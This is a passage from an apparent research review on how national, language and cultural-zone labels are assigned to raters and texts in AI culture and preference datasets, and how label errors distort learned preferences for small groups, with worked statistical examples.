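Vida and colleagues assigned each of ten languages to a "Western", "Eastern" or "Southern" cluster without considering how many people speak it in each country. They listed the countries where the language is official, looked up the cluster in which the Moral Machine's creators had placed each country, and chose the cluster with the most countries. French was labelled Western because seven of its countries and territories were in the Western cluster, six in the Southern and one in the Eastern. France itself is in the Southern cluster, but it counted no more than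 Jersey or Monaco. If Vida and colleagues had counted first-language speakers instead, French would have been Southern.

The same choice affects the human target for any language spoken in several countries. The table shows this for English, using three countries. The speaker numbers are rounded estimates in millions, and the shares of people who would spare the young are invented.

| Country | First-language speakers | All speakers | Would spare the young |
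|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 245 | 300 | 80% |
| United Kingdom | 60 | 65 | 75% |
| India | 0.3 | 130 | 60% |
| **Target for English** | **79.0%** | **74.1%** | **71.7% if countries count equally** |

A model that spares the young in 72% of English dilemmas would almost match the target that counts countries equally, but would miss the one based on first-language speakers by 7 points. Equal weights represent countries rather than individual speakers, and first-language weights leave out nearly everyone in India who uses English. For testing a chatbot, weights based on who writes to it in English would make more sense than any of these, but developers rarely publish such figures.

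Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their translation software did not distinguish the Spanish of Spain from that of Mexico, or British from American English. Even with more precise weights, a model's answer to a Spanish prompt would therefore have to represent every Spanish-speaking country.

### Having a model extract the culture

Some culture datasets take their labels from the content of online posts. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CultureBank*, built theirs from TikTok and Reddit in roughly these steps:

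1. Software selects comments that discuss a culture.
2. A language model extracts the cultural group and the behaviour that the comment attributes to it.
3. Software clusters similar descriptions.
4. A model turns each cluster into a single entry.
5. People check a sample of the entries.

This produced 11,754 entries from TikTok, covering 730 cultural groups, and 11,236 from Reddit. Four annotators checked whether each of 200 entries was correctly formatted, whether they could find related information online, and whether the entry offered a meaningful insight into a culture. They did not check whether the entries were true, because Shi and colleagues considered self-reported experiences too nuanced to fact-check. A common stereotype could pass the online check, since it would be easy to find.

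The label in CultureBank describes the group that a comment is about. If an American who has spent a month in Japan writes that the Japanese avoid talking on trains, the entry belongs under Japan. A cluster may also mix comments from members of a culture and from visitors. Such an entry can be useful as general knowledge, but a developer should not treat it as the view of people from that culture.

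*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) applies culture labels to existing training data. A language model called Command-A labelled 5.6 million texts from ten datasets, including PRISM, by subject area, type of task, kind of cultural content and location, while separate software identified the language. The model's instructions were to give a location only if the text depended on local culture, to use "Unknown" for a purely factual question about a place, and not to call a text cultural just because of its language.

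Three people independently labelled a subset of the texts. The table shows how much they agreed with each other and how much the model agreed with their majority label, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Language | Culture: among people | Culture: model and people | Location: among people | Location: model and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
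| Arabic | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| English | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| French | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Hindi | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Korean | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Chinese (traditional) | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

People often disagreed about the kind of culture in a text, so the model could hardly have matched them all. Sahu and colleagues consider the labels reliable enough for large-scale trends, which is a lower standard than classifying individual texts would require. Agreement on location was much higher, except in Korean. But the location check had only two possible values, while culture had seven, so it doesn't show how often the model would choose the right country from a long list.

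Sahu and colleagues state that the location describes a text's content, not its origin. In their examples, a request to translate a piece of writing into Brazilian Portuguese was labeled "Brazil", although someone who needs that translation may know no Portuguese. A question based on CultureBank was labeled "USA" because the person asking was planning a trip there. The label "United Kingdom" fits a PRISM participant who regretted that "we voted for Brexit", but an American asking about the referendum could easily get the same label.

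These locations also offer a rough test of the practice of assigning one country to each language. In CulturaX, a multilingual collection of web pages, Sahu and colleagues calculated which places the culturally labelled texts in each language were about:

| Language | Most common location | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Brazil, 74.1% | Portugal, 10.7% |
| Amharic | Ethiopia, 73.4% | Turkey, 2.9% |
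| German | Germany, 63.3% | Austria, 8.8% |
| Spanish | Spain, 31.5% | Mexico, 13.5% |
| Arabic | Egypt, 18.7% | Saudi Arabia, 10.8% |
| English | United States, 18.1% | India, 8.3% |

If a developer assigned all the Portuguese texts to Brazil and all the English texts to the United States, the assignments would differ from the model's locations for 26% of the Portuguese texts and 82% of the English texts. These figures do not show who wrote the texts, because a text about Spain may be by a Mexican writer and vice versa. They therefore neither confirm nor refute Vida and colleagues' speculation that most Spanish training text might come from Spain.

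### Diaspora communities and second-language writers

Place, language and topic agree most often for people who live where they grew up, write in its main language and ask about local matters. They diverge for members of a diaspora (people who live outside the country they or their family came from) and for anyone writing in a second language.

The country recorded for a conversation may not match the language or culture in its text. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) selected 37,845 conversations from WildChat-4.8M with "Australia" as the recorded country. Software identified 60.7% as English, 11.3% as Persian, 5.7% as Chinese and 3.1% as Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and Benin. Only 1,288 conversations, or 3.4%, referred to an Australian context such as a local law, university or football league.

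Each method would therefore produce a different "Australian" dataset. Selecting by address keeps all 37,845 conversations. Mapping languages to countries would assign the Persian conversations to Iran, even if Australian citizens had written them. Selecting by topic would leave out 96.6% of the conversations, including those of lifelong Australians who wanted help with code or a short story. It could also include people abroad who were planning to move to Australia.

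Ma and colleagues interpret the mixture of languages as evidence of a multilingual Australia, in which a chatbot helps people deal with English-speaking institutions. This is plausible, since translation was the most common specific task. But fewer than 1% of Australians speak Persian at home, so the Persian share is surprisingly high. A few very active users could explain it, because the study counts conversations instead of people. Some of the conversations could also have come from people in Iran, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, connecting through Australian servers. The study did not examine VPN use.

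WildChat also records which languages each user's browser accepts, but this would not show where the user is, since an Iranian in Sydney and one in Tehran may both have their browsers set to Persian. If many of the Persian messages arrived in the middle of the Australian night, however, that would suggest that the users were elsewhere.

People who write in a second language are harder to identify. An Iranian Australian who writes to a chatbot in English is counted in the same 60.7% as people who have spoken English all their lives. A study of Iranian Australians that selected only Persian texts would miss her and others who prefer English, many of whom probably grew up in Australia. The sample would lean towards recent arrivals and people less comfortable in English, whose values may differ from the rest of the community's.

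This probably affects WildChat as a whole. English makes up 53% of its messages and replies, but the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for only 27% of its IP addresses. The two figures count different things, and some of the gap comes from smaller English-speaking countries and unusually active users. Even so, much of the English text may come from people who normally speak another language. If a developer labels that text "American" or "Western" because it is in English, these people's requests and opinions will count towards a culture that is not theirs, and the data for their own countries will contain only what they wrote in other languages.

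## Grouping people into national cultures and cultural zones

Analysts often use a rater's country label to assign that person a national culture. Some give everyone from a country the same score on a scale of values. Others merge countries into larger groups, such as the cultural zones that Saakyan and colleagues used to predict safety ratings. Both methods rely on national averages, so analysts can assign a rater values she does not hold even when her country label is correct.

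### From survey answers to a position on the map

The best-known grouping comes from the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel based on the World Values Survey. Inglehart founded the survey in 1981, and national teams repeat it about every five years. According to WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey*, they interview a representative sample of adults, mostly face to face in people's homes. The answers become a position on the map in four steps:

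1. Interviewers ask the same questions in every country. The map uses ten of them, including how important God is in the respondent's life.
2. Researchers average each country's answers to each question.
3. They apply factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which averages rise and fall together. In countries where people consider God more important, for example, they also tend to be prouder of their nationality and more opposed to abortion.
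4. They reduce the ten averages to two scores per country. University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data* gives the method as varimax rotation, which turns the two axes so that each question counts mainly towards one of them.

In simplified form, a country's score on one axis is

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅z₅.

Here z is how many standard deviations the country's average answer is from the average of all countries, and w is the question's weight. If a country is 1 standard deviation more secular than average on all five questions and each weight is 0.25, it scores 1.25. A score of zero is the average of the countries in the analysis, so a country's position depends partly on which other countries are included.

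The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. *Inglehart's values*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, lists its five components: the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and whether children should learn obedience and religious faith or independence and determination. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values. Its questions cover trust in other people, happiness, homosexuality, signing petitions, and whether economic and physical security matters more than having a say.

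Researchers interpret the second axis in different ways. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a contrast between individual autonomy and economic and physical security. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes it as measuring independence from kinship obligations, although none of the five questions is about relatives. The same page calls the movement of populations towards secular and self-expression values an "emancipatory moral progression", a phrase that ranks some positions above others. Saakyan and colleagues warn that the map may stigmatise developing countries.

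Inglehart and Welzel estimate that the two axes account for over 70% of the variation between countries in the survey's answers. The axes account for much less of the variation between people, because averaging each country's answers removes the differences within it before the analysis begins.

### What the zones combine and leave out

The map also divides countries into eight zones: African-Islamic, Catholic Europe, Confucian, English-speaking, Latin America, Orthodox Europe, Protestant Europe, and West and South Asia. The boundaries reflect history and religion as well as survey scores. The Philippines is in the Latin America zone, where the World Values Survey had already placed it in *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map (2020)*. Like most of Latin America, the Philippines was a Spanish colony for centuries and is largely Catholic.

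The harmful-content dataset Severity has raters in both Brazil and the Philippines. In an analysis by cultural zone, its "Latin American" group consists of Brazilians and Filipinos, although an analysis by ethnicity would probably count the Filipinos as Asian. A reader who sees only the label "Latin America" would not expect the average to include Filipinos.

People from countries that aren't on the map get no zone. The map covers 111 countries and societies, according to the German science news service idw, so more than 80 of the world's roughly 195 states are missing. Saakyan and colleagues therefore excluded PRISM participants born in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Cuba, Guyana, Honduras, Jamaica, Malawi, Sri Lanka, Sudan and Tonga. From DIVE, they excluded raters born in Barbados, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Kuwait, Nepal, Panama, Sri Lanka, Sudan, Syria and the United Arab Emirates.

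None of the excluded countries is in Europe, and many are poor or have had recent wars. Nothing the raters did made their answers unusable. Analysts could have kept these raters in a separate "no zone" group, but its members would have little in common. They could also have assigned Sri Lanka to West and South Asia on historical grounds, as the map's creators partly do for other countries, but that would assume what the survey is supposed to measure.

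Instead of zones, analysts can use a country's two scores directly, or the four quadrants that the axes form. Saakyan and colleagues tried all three. The table shows how much adding each one changed the AIC of a model without cultural information. A negative number means a better fit. The middle column gives the best result from several ways of using the scores.

| Dataset | Zones | Axis scores | Quadrants |
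|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | −195.9 | −120.0 | −208.6 |
| Severity | −41.7 | −46.4 | −40.5 |
| CulturalFrames | −41.6 | −29.9 | −7.1 |
| DIVE | −7.5 | −14.0 | −10.7 |
| PRISM | −7.3 | +1.8 | +4.7 |
| DICES-990 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 |
| CREHate | +0.4 | −9.1 | −8.1 |
| NLPositionality | +4.4 | −2.2 | +1.2 |

The three numbers for DICES-990 are identical because its raters live in only two countries, the United States and India, which every method separates. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that zones usually fit better than axis scores, but this conclusion relies on a figure of −4.37 for NLPositionality that appears as +4.37 in their main results. With the positive sign, which their AIC values support, zones fit better in three datasets, worse in four and equally well in one.

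In PRISM, zones help predict safety ratings, but the axis scores and quadrants do not. If people in a zone rated chatbots alike because they shared the values on the map, the scores should have helped too. Zones may therefore predict ratings because their members share something else, such as a language, a colonial history or a tendency to discuss certain topics. Quadrants can also combine very different countries. Confucian and Orthodox European countries, for instance, often fall in the same one.

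### Variation within and between countries

A national label is most informative when people in a country resemble each other and differ from people elsewhere. Researchers measure this by dividing the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, into two parts:

between-country share = between-country variance ÷ (between-country variance + within-country variance)

The share is 0 if all countries have the same average, and 1 if everyone within each country gives the same answer.

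Suppose two countries with equal populations have average scores of 50 and 55 on a scale of traditional values, and scores within each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The overall average is 52.5, and each country's average lies 2.5 points from it, so the between-country variance is 2.5² = 6.25. The within-country variance is 10² = 100, so differences between the countries account for 6.25 ÷ 106.25, or 5.9%, of the total variance. The table compares this case with two larger gaps between the country averages.

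| Country averages | Between-country share | Overlap of the two curves | Chance that a random person from the lower-scoring country has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 55 | 5.9% | 80% | 36% |
| 50 and 60 | 20% | 62% | 24% |
| 50 and 70 | 50% | 32% | 8% |

A survey with large samples would easily detect the difference between 50 and 55, and a cultural map would show the countries at separate points. But anyone who used the country label to guess which of two people, one from each country, was more traditional would be wrong more than a third of the time.

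Researchers disagree about what such figures imply for the idea of national culture. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reviews this debate and cites a 2011 article by Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz, who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them. Patricia Greenfield (2014) argues that values vary within countries because people adapt to their local social conditions. On this view, a farmer and a software engineer in the same country may have different values because they live in different social conditions.

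Plamen Akaliyski, Welzel and two colleagues (2021) defend treating nations as cultural units, which they say exert a kind of gravity on their inhabitants. They argue that nationality has a stronger effect than demographic differences within a country or religions that cross borders. Welzel helped to create the map, so he is also defending his own method.

Two statistical points favour the defenders. First, part of the variation within a country is noise from sources such as misread questions and passing moods, which largely cancels out in a national average. If half of the within-country variance in the first example were noise, removing it would raise the between-country share from 5.9% to 11.1%. Second, small differences add up over many questions. An analyst could guess a person's country correctly 60% of the time from one question like the first example, and 84% of the time from 16 such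 questions if their answers were independent within each country. Real answers overlap in content, so the gain would be smaller.

Neither point makes the label a good guide to what a particular rater thinks. An analyst can tell from 16 answers that someone is probably Swedish and still have little idea how she would answer a seventeenth question. Fischer and Schwartz's finding and Akaliyski and colleagues' argument could both be right, because the first matters most for predicting individuals and the second for comparing societies.

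### Whether the questions mean the same everywhere

Comparing countries also requires the questions to measure the same thing in each country, which statisticians call measurement invariance. The weakest form, configural invariance, requires the same questions to group together in every country. Metric invariance also requires each question to be as closely related to the underlying value in one country as in another. To compare averages, researchers normally also need people who hold the value equally strongly to give the same answers on average, whichever country they live in.

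José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016) tested the World Values Survey's value scales and found they lacked configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. For example, in a country where nearly everyone gives God the highest rating, the question about God can hardly distinguish traditional people from secular ones. National pride may indicate traditional values in one country and support for a new democracy in another.

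Welzel and Inglehart replied in the same year that a scale can be valid for comparing countries even if individuals' answers to its questions are not closely related. They judge a scale by whether national averages relate to other national conditions, such as prosperity and democracy, as the theory predicts. Their argument, if correct, justifies comparing countries on the map, but not assigning a country's score to each of its inhabitants.

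Another response is to use a different survey. Wightman and colleagues cite studies that found metric invariance for the short version of Schwartz's values questionnaire in the European Social Survey. This makes comparisons safer, but mainly within Europe, where Alemán and Woods also found fewer problems.

People and models may also interpret the same scale differently. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* asked two small language models to answer as respondents from 30 countries. When the prompt gave a scale only as numbers, one model ranked countries in roughly reverse order on 11 of 42 questions. On ten of these, low numbers meant agreement or a high level of something else. In a follow-up with 22 questions, labelling the ends of the scale in words largely removed the problem. An evaluator who overlooked this could conclude that a model doesn't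 know a culture when it has misread the scale.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about groups. The simplest form is concluding that a particular rater is traditional because the rater's country is traditional on average. A less obvious form is assuming that a relationship between groups also holds between people. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950, using the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had lower illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53), but immigrants were slightly more likely than other people to be illiterate (0.12). Immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

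Language models that simulate survey respondents can capture some of the differences between countries while missing the differences between individuals within them. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, a model given only a respondent's age and gender produced country averages with no relation to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the name of the country raised the correlation to 0.52. Within countries, the correlation between simulated and real individuals stayed near zero even with a profile of 20 attributes (the median never exceeded 0.03 in the main tests). A simple regression on five demographic attributes reached 0.21, so the profiles did contain usable information.

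Both models were far smaller than today's leading ones, which may do better. Still, the result shows why success with national averages isn't evidence that a model represents individual people. The models' country averages weren't especially good either. Averaging the real answers of neighbouring countries, without any language model, gave a correlation of 0.55 and much smaller errors.

Models that rely on country names often seem to understate national differences. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates with survey averages for 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The spread between societies in GPT-5's estimates was only 49% of the spread in the survey. A model can thus understate differences between countries as well as within them.

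### Chatbot preferences in five countries

The 15,000-person survey behind Community Alignment used the map's two axes to measure what people want from a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. For 70% of the prompts, they prepared one response for each end of a map axis and a third that balanced the two. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose among the three prepared responses and a fourth from a language model.

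The researchers gave a secular-rational or self-expression choice 1 point, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional or survival one 0, then averaged each person's points on each axis. The main analysis excluded choices of the fourth response. Someone who picked three secular responses, two balanced ones and one traditional one would score 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Scores clustered around the middle, but in all five countries a substantial share of people fell clearly within each of the four quadrants.

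Some of this spread must be noise, because each person saw only about seven prompts per axis. If everyone had chosen among the three prepared responses at random, about a quarter would still have scored above 0.7 or below 0.3 on a given axis. The published averages can't show how much of the variation reflects lasting differences between people. A preference for a secular travel tip may also reveal little about a person's religion.

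The map gives the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India one position each, but participants from each country are spread across all four quadrants. Even if part of that spread is noise, a developer who adjusted a chatbot to a country's position would probably give many people there responses they did not prefer.

### Country and the match between people and models

The largest recent test of country labels against other attributes uses the European Social Survey of 2023–2024, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. Wightman and colleagues put its questions on values and opinions to ten commercial models, 20 times each, and took each model's most frequent answer. They then calculated how closely each model matched each respondent. For one question, the match is

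match = 1 − |a − m| ÷ R,

where a is the person's answer, m is the model's and R is the number of possible answers. If a person chooses 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the model chooses 5, the match is 1 − 3/11 = 0.73. A person's overall score is the average over all questions that every model answered.

Country of residence alone explained 7.3% to 27.8% of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. For every model, country explained about as much as, or more than, 15 social attributes together, including education, income, occupation and religion. Country and the social attributes combined explained 27.8% to 42.8%, so each adds information the other lacks.

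These percentages describe variation in how well a model matches people, not variation in people's values. Suppose everyone in one country answers 2, everyone in another answers 8, and a model answers 5. Country explains all the variation in people's answers but none of the variation in match, because everyone has a match of 0.73. If the model answers 2 instead, country explains all the variation in match too, although people's answers are the same. This is why the figure can range from 7.3% to 27.8% across the ten models even though the respondents don't change. The study therefore can't settle the dispute between Fischer and Schwartz and their critics.

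Countries could differ in match because some have more university graduates or more religious people. To check this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that each country had roughly the same social composition, but the differences between countries hardly shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. Something else about the countries must matter, such as their politics, their media or a social attribute that the survey did not record.

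The result also depends on which questions are used to measure values. When the researchers used only the 21 questions from Schwartz's questionnaire, in which people say how much they resemble a described person, country explained much less for most models. The full set includes opinions on topics such as same-sex couples and climate change, which may depend more on national debates. A developer who wants a chatbot to reflect basic values would therefore have less reason to sort people by country than one who wants it to reflect political opinions.

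Europe is also a limited test, since Sweden may differ much less from Bulgaria than from Bangladesh. All the questions were in English, so the study does not show whether the models would have matched Bulgarians better in Bulgarian.

### Minorities and regional cultures

A minority has little influence on a national average, even if a survey represents it fairly. Bali is mostly Hindu, while Indonesia as a whole is mostly Muslim. WVS Indonesia reports that 54 of the 2,306 respondents in the latest Indonesian sample were from Bali. If the Balinese averaged 9 on some question and everyone else averaged 5, the national average would be 5.09. An analyst could look at the Balinese separately, but percentages based on 54 people have a margin of error of about 13 points.

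Some regions may have no respondents. The survey's rules require samples to cover at least 95% of a country's population, and let teams leave out regions with less than 1–3% of it for practical reasons. The Indonesian sample includes nobody from Aceh, Maluku or Papua (the list includes no reason), but a Papuan rater would still receive the Indonesian score.

Migrants can also be missing. The rules require teams to interview residents, not just citizens, where migrants make up more than half the population. This suggests that teams elsewhere may interview only citizens. An analyst who sorts raters by residence could then give a Nigerian citizen living in Amsterdam a Dutch score, even though nobody in her position was interviewed for it.

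A few regions have their own entries. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, which combines the world survey with its European counterpart, lists Northern Ireland, Puerto Rico, Hong Kong and Macau separately. Northern Ireland has about 1.9 million people, while the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh has well over 200 million but no separate entry. Which regions appear depends on how survey teams and governments are organised, and little on how distinctive the regions are.

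Religious and ethnic minorities are often spread across a country, so regional labels would not identify them. In the European study, Muslims had the lowest match with the models of any social group, 0.035 below the average. People who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority were 0.01 below the average. The gap between the best-matched country, Sweden, and the worst-matched, Bulgaria, was 0.09. The group figures pool respondents from all 30 countries, so they don't show how well a model matches Muslims in Sweden, for example.

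Researchers can also look for cultural groups without deciding their boundaries in advance. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, to World Values Survey answers from ten countries. The method uses patterns of agreement to test whether a country's people share one set of answers or form several groups with different ones. They found that models often misrepresented these patterns by showing either too little agreement or far too much. However, a group found this way may have no name or official statistics, which would make its members hard to recruit.

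In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) object to using opinion surveys to define a culture. They define a culture as what a group regards as its own, whether the group is a nation, a people, a town or a set of fans. Portuguese people of all levels of education enjoy fado music, for example, so sorting survey answers by education would miss something they share. This is a reasonable objection to treating survey averages as a complete account of culture, but knowing that a group enjoys fado won't help a developer predict which chatbot responses its members find offensive.

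Some datasets cover regional cultures. BertaQA has about 4,700 multiple-choice questions in Basque and English, some about Basque culture and others about topics of worldwide interest. BertaQA found that general-purpose models did worse on the Basque topics, a gap that a test labelled only "Spain" could easily hide. Branco and colleagues suspect that even these lower scores are too high, because Basque names in the questions give the models clues.

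One dataset has 327 questions about Portugal, written by nine students aged 19 to 25. One of its rules is that anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal should know the answer. This rule keeps out obscure trivia but also excludes a festival that everyone in the Azores knows and few people in Lisbon have heard of.

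## How label errors distort the preferences a model learns

A few members of a large group who are mislabeled as members of a small group can considerably change the preferences recorded for the small group. Statisticians calculate this effect with a misclassification matrix, a table of the probability of each recorded label for each true group.

### The misclassification matrix

Suppose 900 of 1,000 raters belong to group A and 100 to group B. All of them choose between the same two responses, X and Y. In A, 70% prefer X, but in B only 30% do. Five per cent of each group carry the other group's label, which gives this matrix:

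| True group | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 95% |

Multiplying each row by the size of the group shows who carries each label:

| Label | Members of A | Members of B | Total | Choose X | Support for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 855 | 5 | 860 | 600 | 69.8% |
| B | 45 | 95 | 140 | 60 | 42.9% |

The error rates are equal, but group A is nine times as large as group B, so 45 members of A are labelled B, while only five members of B are labelled A. As a result, about 32% of the people labelled B belong to A. This raises B's measured support for X from 30% to 43%, while A's is still 70% after rounding.

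For any number of groups, the support for X recorded under label k is

q_k = (s₁M₁ₖp₁ + s₂M₂ₖp₂ + …) ÷ (s₁M₁ₖ + s₂M₂ₖ + …).

Here s is a true group's share of all raters, p is its support for X, and M₁ₖ is the probability that a member of group 1 gets label k. The result is an average of the true groups' preferences, weighted by how many raters from each group get label k.

The matrix can also describe proxy errors. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* that the true and recorded groups can be of different kinds. The rows might be languages spoken at home and the columns countries of residence. A missing category is a row without a matching column. On the American census forms that had no Middle Eastern category, about 85% of the Middle Eastern row would fall under "White".

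### Bradley–Terry with group labels

The Bradley–Terry model in its basic form has no term for the rater. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, add one by attaching the group's name or number to the prompt, so that the same response can have a different reward for each group g:

P(X preferred to Y in group g) = σ(r(x, g, X) − r(x, g, Y)).

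A model flexible enough to fit each label separately learns a reward difference of ln(q ÷ (1 − q)), where q is the recorded support for X. With correct labels, B's difference would be ln(0.3 ÷ 0.7) = −0.85. With the errors above, it is ln(60 ÷ 80) = −0.29. The model still ranks Y first for B, but the learned preference is about a third as strong as it would be with correct labels.

The next table varies the error rate in A and keeps the rate in B at 5%.

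| Members of A labelled B | Share of label B from A | Recorded support for X | Learned reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 1% | 9% | 33% | −0.69 |
| 5% | 32% | 43% | −0.29 |
| 10.6% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 65% | 56% | +0.25 |

When about 10.6% of A's members are mislabeled as B, the B label covers 95 people from each group, and B's preference disappears from the data. At higher error rates, the model learns that B prefers X. Errors among B's members matter much less. If 20% of them were mislabeled as A, rather than 5%, and A's error rate stayed at 5%, the recorded support for X among people labeled B would rise only from 43% to 44%.

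The responses B's users then see depend on how strongly the developer optimises for reward. In the standard method, training maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model, scaled by a number β. If the original model was equally likely to give X or Y, the trained one gives X with probability σ(reward difference ÷ β). With β = 1, the 5% error rate raises B's chance of getting X from 30% to 43%. With β = 0.1, the same error rate raises that chance from 0.02% to only 5%, but an error rate of 20% in A raises it to 92%. Strong optimisation can therefore hide the effect of moderate label errors, but once the learned preference reverses, it gives nearly all of B's users the response that most of them like less.

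With three or more responses, the top one can change sooner. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the model's input doesn't capture, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by their average chance of beating the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also connects this rule to reward learning. *Distributional Preference Learning* includes the rater's identity among these missing differences, and a label that covers members of two groups hides which group a rater belongs to.

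Suppose everyone in B ranks Y first, Z second and X third, while everyone in A ranks Z first, X second and Y third. If raters compare every pair equally often, Z overtakes Y under label B once more than a third of the people labelled B belong to A, even though every real member of B puts Y first. In the example, this happens at an error rate of only about 5.3% in A.

A developer can't detect this from the group's average choices. Support of 43% could mean that members of B are nearly indifferent, that they answer carelessly, or that a third of the people labeled B belong to another group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models with a separate parameter for how closely each annotator's choices follow the reward. Such a model could treat mislabeled people as careless members of B.

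### Why small groups are most at risk

The smaller the group, the fewer errors it takes to erase its preference. With the same preferences and 5% of B's members mislabelled, the critical error rate in A is 10.6% if B makes up a tenth of all raters, 5% if it makes up a twentieth, and just under 1% if it makes up a hundredth. PRISM has 14 participants under "Middle Eastern / Arab". If seven of them belonged elsewhere, half of the group would be mislabelled, but they would make up less than 0.5% of all participants.

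*The perils of cherry picking* (Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner, 2015) examines a large American election survey that other researchers had used to estimate how many non-citizens vote. Some respondents answered the citizenship question in both 2010 and 2012. Of those who said they were citizens in 2010, 99.9% said so again in 2012, but 20 people said they were not. Only 85 people reported being non-citizens both times, so the 20 made up 19% of those who reported being non-citizens in 2012. According to voting records, three of the 20 had voted in 2010, but none of the 85 had.

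Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that errors explain all the apparent voting by non-citizens. The researchers they criticised have defended their estimate. The dispute is about a few voters, but misclassified people clearly contaminated the small group recorded as non-citizens. An error rate of 0.1%, which survey researchers would normally ignore, may have supplied nearly a fifth of its members.

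### When people with the wrong label differ from their group

The worked example assumes that errors are unrelated to preferences, so that the 45 members of A labelled B like X as often as other members of A do. This may be false for migrants. Suppose a researcher wants to group people by where they live now, and the 45 have moved from country B to country A without updating their profiles. The result depends on what they prefer:

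| Support for X among the 45 | Recorded support under label B | Learned reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49% | −0.03 |
| 70%, like A as a whole | 43% | −0.29 |
| 50% | 36% | −0.56 |
| 30%, like B | 30% | −0.85 |

If the migrants have kept the preferences of people in B, their outdated labels do not distort B's result. Those labels would also predict the migrants' preferences better than correct ones.

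Label errors can also make a group look more extreme than it is. Suppose 40 of B's 100 members are labelled A, and nobody from A is labelled B. If 45% of those 40 and 20% of the other 60 prefer X, then 30% of the whole group prefers X. But only the 60 are labelled B, so the model learns a difference of −1.39 instead of −0.85. This could happen if software or an observer recognises only the most typical members of a group. Similarly, some funeral directors seem to record Native identity only when there is an obvious sign of it.

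There is good evidence that inferred labels violate this assumption. *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (Argyle and Barber, 2023) examined a common method that predicts Americans' race from their surname and where they live. The method's errors were strongly correlated with demographic and socioeconomic factors, and its error rates were related to political characteristics. If these traits affect what people want from a chatbot, the errors will be related to preferences too.

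The example also assumes that the true group sizes are known. A developer with only the labels would conclude that B makes up 14% of the raters instead of 10%. A recruitment quota hides the problem. If a platform fills 100 places for B from this population, about 32 will go to members of A, but the sample will match its target exactly by label.

Finally, the calculation uses one fixed matrix, which assumes that the chance of a particular error depends only on a person's true group. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) makes the same assumption about labels that software assigns. The assumption often looks doubtful for these labels, since language identification makes more mistakes on short texts. It could also fail for raters, because false locations were much more of a problem on MTurk than on Prolific, so a matrix measured on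 one platform may be wrong for the other.

### When label errors do no harm

Label errors can't distort what a model learns if it never uses the labels. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) states this as a lemma. In the example, 660 of the 1,000 raters choose X whatever their labels, and one pooled model learns a reward difference of +0.66. Label errors can still affect the model if the developer weights the groups or if wrong labels affected who was recruited.

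Pooling also harms B's users, who get a model that prefers X. In tests with controlled preference data, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found that averaging everyone's preferences systematically disadvantages minority preference groups. Flawed labels can be better than none. Even when 20% of A carries B's label, the difference learned for B is +0.25, which is closer to the true −0.85 than the pooled value of +0.66 is. If errors are unrelated to preferences, this holds as long as members of B are more likely than members of A to carry B's label. Separate models have less data for each group, however, so if the labels are very poor, the loss of precision may outweigh the benefit of separating the groups.

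Label errors also do no harm if the groups agree. If 70% of group A and 70% of group B prefer X, then 70% of any mixture of the two will prefer X, provided that the mislabeled people are typical of their groups. Judging by the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Saakyan and colleagues, a wrong country label is probably less harmful in data about travel tips than in data about offensive content.

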